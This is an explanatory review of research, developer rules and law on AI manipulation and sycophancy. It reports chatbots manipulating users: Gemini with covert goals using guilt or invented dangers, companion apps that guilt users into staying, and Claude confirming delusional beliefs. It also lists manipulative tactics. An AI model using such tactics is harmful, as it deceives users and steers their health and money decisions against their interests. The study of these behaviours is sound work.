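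Testers can instead have a second language model play the statin user, which lets them run thousands of longer conversations, including some too harmful to try on people. But a change in the simulated user's stated views is weak evidence that a person would be persuaded.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different conversations are the best way to show that a model caused a change. They are expensive, and researchers can't ethically persuade heart patients to stop taking their medication, so they use invented or minor decisions. Developers can also search records of ordinary conversations, where the stakes are real and there are enough users to reveal rare problems. But these records have no comparison group and seldom show what the user did afterwards.

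### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, their own company's model. The 10,101 participants were in the UK, the US and India. In each country, one experiment was about public policy, one about finance and one about health. For example, participants gave their views on police use of live facial recognition, divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between a fast sleeping tablet that can cause grogginess and a slower one with few side effects.

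The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues. In the second, it had a covert goal but no instructions to use such cues, and it had instructions not to deceive people or invent information. In the third, participants turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI. The conversations with Gemini lasted at least five rounds.

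The researchers looked for eight cues:

- making the person feel guilty
- exaggerating or inventing dangers
- turning the person against another group
- casting doubt on the people, media or institutions around them
- making them doubt their own perception or memory
- making false promises
- pressing them to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

A language model judge checked every reply in the policy experiments for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a covert goal. A model can therefore manipulate people without being told to.

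In the conversations behind the 8.8% figure, Gemini still had a covert goal of persuading people, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The researchers also ran conversations with simulated users and told some models only to help the user decide, which is closer to ordinary use. Cues appeared in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% for models with a covert goal and 64.5% for models told to manipulate. The last two rates are more than double those with real people, so tests with simulated users may exaggerate how often a model manipulates.

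### How far to trust the judge

The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge more than with the ordinary raters, but their agreement with the judge was still only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

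Errors of this kind matter most when cues are rare. Suppose the judge catches 94% of replies with cues but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The true rates would then be about 4% rather than 8.8%, and about 28% rather than 30.3%. The finding that instructions greatly increase manipulation is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure for a model with only a covert goal.

### What changed people's minds

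Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or leaned towards the promoted option moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. They counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint to the promoted side. The table shows the share of eligible participants whose belief strengthened.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a covert goal only | Gemini told to use cues |
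|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The researchers report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people who talked to the model instructed to use cues strengthened their belief and 328 did not, which gives odds of 316 ÷ 328, or 0.96. Among people who saw the cards, the odds were 99 ÷ 489, or 0.20. Dividing the first by the second (before rounding) gives an odds ratio of 4.76, where 1 would mean no difference. The share of people who strengthened their belief was 49% with the model and 17% with the cards, or about 2.9 times as high, so the odds ratio of 4.76 doesn't mean they were 4.76 times as likely to do so.

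On health, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. The odds were 300 ÷ 300 for the model and 315 ÷ 231 for the cards, an odds ratio of 0.73. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick rigidly to the information it had. Participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects.

The cards also differed between subjects. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, while the finance cards changed few minds. Among people who talked to Gemini instructed to use cues, 59% held their belief more strongly afterward in health and 49% in finance. Compared with the cards, however, Gemini seems very effective in finance and ineffective in health. The apparent differences between subjects may therefore be due as much to the cards as to the model.

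More cues did not reliably produce more persuasion. In the policy experiments, cues were more than three times as common when Gemini had instructions to use them, but beliefs strengthened about equally often. With the instructions, beliefs did strengthen more often in finance and flip more often in health. The judge checked only the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether cues caused those increases.

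People were less likely to move towards Gemini's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. The researchers revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

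### Petitions, money and countries

After the policy conversations, participants could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. About 34% of those who saw the cards signed a petition that matched the promoted view, compared with 39% and 40% of the two groups that talked to Gemini. Donations rose from 12% to about 15%, which could be due to chance. In finance, 52% of the card group staked some of an extra bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 60% and 62% of the Gemini groups. Talking to Gemini made no clear difference to how many people gave up part of their bonus to try a supplement.

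The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants didn't know this until afterwards, so the choices felt real. However, participants could lose at most a small bonus. Someone deciding what to do with their pension might be more careful, or more easily frightened, than a participant staking £1.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so findings from one country may not hold in another. Indian participants were more likely to sign or pay in the policy and health experiments, although their beliefs strengthened less often. This doesn't show that one population is easier to manipulate, because the researchers combined all three conditions for these comparisons, including the people who saw only cards, and used different policies and funds in India.

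### Separating manipulation from persuasion

No group in these experiments talked to an honest model that openly argued for the same option. The Levers study found that conversation can persuade people more than a static message even without manipulation, so a gain over the cards could come from relevant facts or patient explanation. Akbulut and colleagues accept this, and call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it includes both manipulation and honest persuasion.

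A fairer test would add a group that talks to a model that is open about its goal, uses accurate evidence and has been told to mention the main drawbacks. Researchers could also ask people afterwards to name the risks of their choice. If two versions of the model changed people's beliefs equally, but only one group could name the risks, the average change in belief would not show this important difference.

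One short conversation also can't show what happens when someone confides in the same assistant for months. The assistant might become more influential as the user comes to depend on it, or less influential as the user learns to recognize its tricks.

### Simulated users and attempts at harmful persuasion

*CogManip*, a benchmark from Yue and colleagues, had 13 models each play an assistant in 1,000 four-turn conversations about emotional support, shopping, life plans, public issues and unclear rules. An automated judge scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 each, for a maximum total of 150. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 averaged above 30, significantly higher than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as those four but scored lower, which suggests that a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative.

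The design makes high scores likely. Every model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. The judge could read the model's private planning as well as its replies, and was instructed not to "give 0 lightly". It could count a single extra sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model had planned it. The correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.459, so either set accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

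Yue and colleagues also found that simulated users resisted less when manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weak evidence about how people respond, because GPT-4o played the users and was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness. Another version of GPT-4o then scored both the manipulation and the resistance from the same conversation. The benchmark is more useful for comparing how far models will go to pursue a hidden goal than for estimating how often they manipulate people in ordinary use.

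Other benchmarks test whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion at all. Yue and colleagues describe two of them. APE gives a model the chance to persuade a simulated person on a harmful topic, and PersuSafety checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories when told to promote them, which is also evidence about whether models will attempt harmful persuasion.

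The danger a model poses depends on both how willing it is to attempt harmful persuasion and how persuasive it is. A model that attempts 5% of harmful requests and persuades 40% of its targets would succeed in 2% of cases, while one that attempts 90% and persuades only 10% would succeed in 9%. A test of persuasiveness alone would rank the first model as more dangerous.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

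Some of the clearest examples of manipulation in commercial products come from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. Most of the apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking.

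The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for tactics such as guilt, hints of a reward for staying, or language suggesting that the user couldn't leave. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so a companion chatbot can respond to a farewell without manipulating the user.

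The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for five apps and excludes Flourish; with Flourish, it would be 31%. GPT-4o played the user for four messages and the researchers then sent a prepared goodbye, although the abstract calls these goodbyes "real farewells". The audit shows how the apps respond to a typical farewell soon after a conversation starts, but not how often their actual users encounter these tactics.

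De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
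| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The increase in engagement of "up to 14×" that the paper reports is in the number of messages, while time in the chat rose about sixfold at most, from a very low level.

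People seemed to stay for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative replies. Among 250 participants who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than 40% were polite about it.

The most effective tactic also drew negative reactions least often. Of the users who kept writing after the "one more thing" reply, 4% reacted negatively, compared with 33% after the chatbot pretended to grab them. A company that removed only the lines users complained about could therefore leave its most effective tactic in place.

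Manipulation may not explain the whole increase. The ordinary goodbye closed the conversation, while most of the other replies invited an answer, so a harmless question such as "Did you enjoy our chat?" might also have kept people a little longer. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

### Signs of harm in ordinary conversations

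Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, a general-purpose assistant. They measured disempowerment rather than manipulation. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This can happen without the assistant pursuing any goal, and users often ask for the reply that harms them.

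Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day.

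The true rates could be higher, because many people never return to tell the assistant what happened. But small classifier errors can inflate such low rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of about 0.02%, which is higher than the 0.018%.

When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by making things up. In some severe cases, users described ordinary events as proof of a plot against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users then built on those answers and asked for more. None of the eight cues in the DeepMind experiments covers this kind of agreement, so a model could do well in those experiments and still reinforce a delusion.

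About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of abuse or suicidal thoughts. The potential for harm was higher in these conversations and in those where users were strongly attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. These are correlations, but they suggest that experiments with healthy, paid volunteers may miss the people most at risk.

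Among the conversations that users rated, those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief received more positive ratings than average, presumably because the user didn't yet know they had been misled. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic training signal, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies this model preferred did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones.

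Potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people giving feedback may also have changed. The study covered only Claude, so other assistants could have different rates.

### Do warnings help?

Accurate warnings can greatly reduce a manipulative model's effect on people's beliefs. Smith and colleagues tested warnings with a model that had a harmful hidden goal. After the third reply, the warned group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked suspicious replies, and users could open them to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's goal without warnings and 3.3 points with them.

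This is also useful evidence about assistants with undisclosed commercial aims, although the experiment wasn't designed to test advertising. One participant asked the model to "stop pushing the paid apps". No participants talked to an honest adviser for comparison, so some of the 15.3 points may reflect the ordinary influence of advice.

The main obstacle to using such an interface is detecting manipulation reliably. In the experiment, the model planned its tactics before each reply, and the interface read the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model barely agreed with the two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

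Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 replies are manipulative, and the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the honest replies. It would raise 495 false alarms alongside the 90 correct warnings, so only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. Users might learn to ignore the warnings, or stop trusting good advice.

It's also unclear which part of the interface helped. Everyone in the warned group saw both the notice and the tags, so a single blunt warning might have produced most of the effect. In earlier interviews, people liked short tags beside the replies but mostly ignored a detailed panel that stayed open.

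Warnings didn't make most people confront the model. About 40% of the warned group's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface with such warnings could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would be better off leaving.

Companies could disclose some hidden goals without a detector. If a company tells its assistant to sell a particular supplement, the company already knows about the goal and can disclose it to users before they ask whether to stop taking their statin. Goals that a model picked up in training are harder to disclose, because the developer may not know about them.

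## What do developers' rules and the law require?

Both the law and the rules that developers write for their own models affect whether a company may give its assistant a hidden goal, such as selling supplements. The developers' rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, are more detailed.

### What the rules ask of a model

OpenAI has changed its position on how far a model should argue with users. In the first Model Spec, from May 2024, it instructed the assistant not to try to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the approved reply was "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!"

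In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the aim as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to be a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

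The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Under it, the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest, support human agency and act with care. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and it should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

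According to a passage on paternalism that Mowshowitz quotes, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on honesty. It says Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, and it counts false impressions created by technically true statements (paltering) as deception. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, which is similar to the disclosure test described earlier.

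| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Be truthful by default, and say what is uncertain | State clear facts plainly, even if they are unwelcome |
| Disagreement | Raise what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them | Voice concerns, then respect choices that are the user's to make |
| Contested politics | Be objective, but take a side if asked | Give balanced information, and don't volunteer opinions |
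| Flattery | Don't say things just because the user wants to hear them | Don't flatter, or encourage reliance the user wouldn't endorse |
| Getting round reason | Don't steer the user towards an agenda | Use only evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant |

Other companies' rules include less about correcting users. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app, first published in 2024, rule out medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus and could seriously harm someone, which would include telling the statin user that the drug does more harm than good. On political subjects, Google wants Gemini to present several points of view unless the user asks for a particular one.

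xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. The prompt at the time told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That could help when an authority is wrong, but a model that followed it clumsily might give a video about poisonous statins as much credit as the trials.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. It is mainly about keeping people in control of AI systems and able to shut them down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

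### The statin user under two sets of rules

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules support roughly the same first reply to the statin user. The assistant should correct the claim, give the evidence, help with the message to the doctor and leave the decision to the user. The rules differ more clearly on what someone can instruct the model to do.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, which users and developers can change only by explicit instruction. OpenAI thinks that an explicit request for "a different factual stance" keeps the change visible. So if a user writes, "From now on, answer as if statins do more harm than good," the model could comply unless the rules on harm prevented it, as they might if the user were a heart patient.

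Claude could also write an essay against statins or play a character who distrusts them. Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which are statements the model presents as true, and both Claude and the user understand that an essay or a role isn't one. But Claude shouldn't sincerely tell the user that statins do more harm than good, even if the user clearly asks it to.

The difference could matter ten messages later, if the user asks, "So is it safe for me to stop?" Claude should drop the role and answer truthfully. A model following OpenAI's rules would have to work out whether the earlier instruction still applied, and should probably decide that it didn't, because someone who asks about their own safety wants a true answer.

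The rules also differ when the instruction comes from a business. Anthropic allows businesses to limit what Claude talks about, but not to turn it against users by deceiving them or manipulating them psychologically against their own interests. If a supplement shop's system prompt told Claude to dwell on the side effects of statins and never mention the benefits, Claude would break that rule by complying, even if everything it said were true.

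OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover the shop's chatbot, where objectivity is a default that the shop can explicitly change within OpenAI's safety limits. OpenAI's model might still refuse, but more likely because the message could endanger the customer's health than because it was slanted.

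Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would show how much one-sidedness is acceptable when a shop promotes its products, as customers expect it to.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training can lag behind changes to the text, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or fail to cover unusual situations. OpenAI also released a set of tests based on the Model Spec, and newer models comply more often in them. A small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

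On the day it published the new text, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update went to people using ChatGPT for free or on the cheapest paid plan, but didn't change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

Anthropic has found a similar gap between its rules and Claude's behaviour. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, an Anthropic analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was more common in these two subjects than in the others Anthropic examined, perhaps because few such questions have a checkable answer and because contradicting someone about their faith or their partner seems unkind.

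Both companies also measure political even-handedness. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model the same task from two opposing sides, such as arguing for and then against rent control. A grader checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

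Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, so the small differences between the top four models mean little. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model could get a high score by arguing equally well for a true claim and a false one, or by inventing as many statistics for the left as for the right.

OpenAI's October 2025 test for political bias used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily partisan. OpenAI checked whether replies gave political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or amplified the user's slant. It reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any bias. The second figure understates how often political replies are biased, because it is a share of all replies and most of them have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies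 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1 in 100 political replies was biased.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that what OpenAI calls bias looks more like sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that people tend to prefer replies that match their own politics, so training on their preferences could teach a model to lean left with some users and right with others. Such a model could look neutral if its answers were averaged over all users. A good test should therefore compare the model's answers to the same question from users with different politics.

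An outside study had less flattering results. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' replies to political questions. People saw most models as left-leaning, and Republicans and Democrats often agreed. Telling the models to be neutral made them seem less slanted. These perceptions don't prove bias, since people can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one, but they still matter because people who think an assistant favours the other party are harder to correct.

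### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

OpenAI decided to track an ability only if the harm it could cause was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly, because its political effects mostly fade within months and any damage to an election would be hard to trace to a particular model. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

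But the Levers study shows that persuasion can be measured. The Model Spec also only partly substitutes for tracking it, because it describes how a model should behave, while a safety framework requires the company to find out what the model could do if told to persuade. OpenAI could follow its Model Spec closely and still not notice that a new model was twice as persuasive as the last.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It later reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the model used in the nine experiments described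 earlier, had not reached the threshold.

The wording sets a very high threshold. A model that frightened a few hundred people into bad investments would not meet it. Google's framework is meant to deal with disasters, so it leaves ordinary manipulation to the company's other rules and the law.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

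To establish manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, a regulator has to show that an AI system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have been intended to distort people's behaviour, or have had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also have led people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

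Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it does require distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness and grief aren't on the list, although they may be what makes some users of companion apps easiest to influence.

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act in February 2025. They aren't binding, since only the courts can settle what the law means. They list physical, psychological and financial harm, and say that whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe and lasting it is and how many people it affects. They also say a system can fall under the ban on manipulation if it learned to manipulate during training, even if nobody intended it to. This avoids much of the argument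 about whether a language model has intentions.

The table shows how the ban might apply to three examples.

| Example | Manipulative technique? | Significant harm likely? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant frightens a heart patient into staying on a statin | Yes | No, the drug probably helps them | Allowed |
| A chatbot invents dangers, and thousands of heart patients stop their statins | Yes | Yes | Banned |
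| A companion app uses guilt to keep a user for another minute | Yes | Not from one incident | Allowed, unless the harm builds up |

In a Commission example much like the first, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The ban would not cover it, even if giving up caused them some discomfort and stress. The ban applies only when there is harm in the outcome as well as in the process. Someone who values autonomy for its own sake will find that unsatisfying, because the chatbot still bypasses the smoker's reasoning.

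The second example depends on the number of patients. If one heart patient gives up statins for five years, the chance that this causes a heart attack, stroke or similar event is about 10%. A company could argue that harm to that person was unlikely. If 10,000 patients do the same, about 1,000 will probably have such an event because of it. The Act counts harm to groups, so an argument based on all 10,000 patients should succeed where one based on a single patient might fail.

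There are good reasons for a ban to require significant harm. Advertisers, charities and friends use a little emotional pressure, and a ban on all of it would be impossible to enforce and could cover a lot of legitimate speech. But the companion apps that tried to stop users from leaving mostly delayed them by a minute or two at a time. A regulator would have to show that these delays added up to something serious, such as lost sleep or dependence, and there is little evidence that they do.

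The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can cover some of what Article 5 of the AI Act leaves out. It bans practices that mislead or pressure consumers into commercial decisions they would not otherwise have made, and unlike Article 5, it does not require significant harm. The Commission counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A companion app that lies to keep paying customers talking may therefore breach the directive even if it does not breach Article 5.

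The EU also has a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code defines it as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

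OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, three months after it removed persuasion from its own tracked categories.

### Federal purchasing and consumer protection in the United States

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

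The order applies only to what the government buys, but a company may not want to maintain separate models for officials and everyone else. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the order's requirements into their contracts. A Reuters report cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison said this requires companies to measure political bias if they want to sell to the government.

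For everyone else, the main protection is consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If the supplement shop's chatbot told customers that statins don't work, that would probably be deceptive advertising. If someone's free assistant agreed with them that statins don't work, the case would be harder to make, because the company isn't using the claim to sell anything.

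New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear, in certain circumstances, that the user is talking to a machine. California's law also requires regular reminders for children to take a break and lets injured users sue.

Neither law bans the guilt trips that companion apps use when people try to leave. An early draft of California's bill would have restricted features that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that part. Washington state passed a law in 2026 that addresses manipulative ways of keeping children engaged, and it takes effect in January 2027. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human probably won't stop the guilt trips from working, since the people in the farewell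 experiment who kept chatting already knew they were talking to an AI.

The courts may set stricter standards than legislators. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

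These claims are allegations, and they concern both what the product says and how the company describes it. If the states win on the second point, a developer that advertises an accurate and caring assistant could be liable if the assistant tells users whatever they want to hear. The cases could also backfire if developers decide that refusing all medical questions is safest.

### Who decides what is true?

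Many people object to rules about truth because such rules give companies or governments the power to decide what is true. Doctors and officials have been confidently wrong before, and an assistant required to follow the consensus would repeat their mistakes to a billion people. OpenAI shares part of this worry, saying that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

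xAI's experience shows how much power a single instruction can have. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and started publishing its prompts in response. That July, xAI removed a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Other changes to Grok may have contributed, but the people reading its answers had no say in any of them.

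Governments can misuse such rules too. The American order requires neutrality, but it gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. A company that wants federal contracts may avoid anything officials could connect with that phrase, including accurate findings about discrimination. A government with different politics could keep the order's structure and change the example.

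One reply is that an assistant also influences what users believe when it leaves a false claim uncorrected, such as the one in the message the statin user wants help with. If developers had no rules on truth, training data and users' ratings would determine how the assistant handles such claims, and ratings tend to favour agreement.

Rules can specify how a model should handle evidence without giving it a list of approved conclusions. A model can report what trials found, how large they were and what they left uncertain, and the user can check. This works well for statins, where the evidence is strong and public, but less well for rent control, because someone still has to decide which studies to mention and whether a question is settled enough to answer plainly. A developer could follow its own rules exactly and still mislead people by classing a live dispute as settled fact.

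Publishing the rules lets outsiders see where a developer has drawn the line between persuasion and manipulation, and argue about it. Mowshowitz could criticise OpenAI's changes line by line because both versions were public. But outsiders can't learn from the rules what a model learned in training or what a business has put in its system prompt. Letting users choose between assistants also protects them, though less so if they choose the one that agrees with them.

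The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that favour particular conclusions on disputed subjects than against a rule that an assistant should report strong evidence accurately. It is also stronger against governments than against companies, because a user who distrusts one developer can switch to another, while a government can pressure all developers at once. Article 5 avoids some of this danger by targeting harmful techniques instead of false statements. Regulators still have to decide what is true when they call a technique deceptive, but they also have to prove that someone was likely to be harmed.
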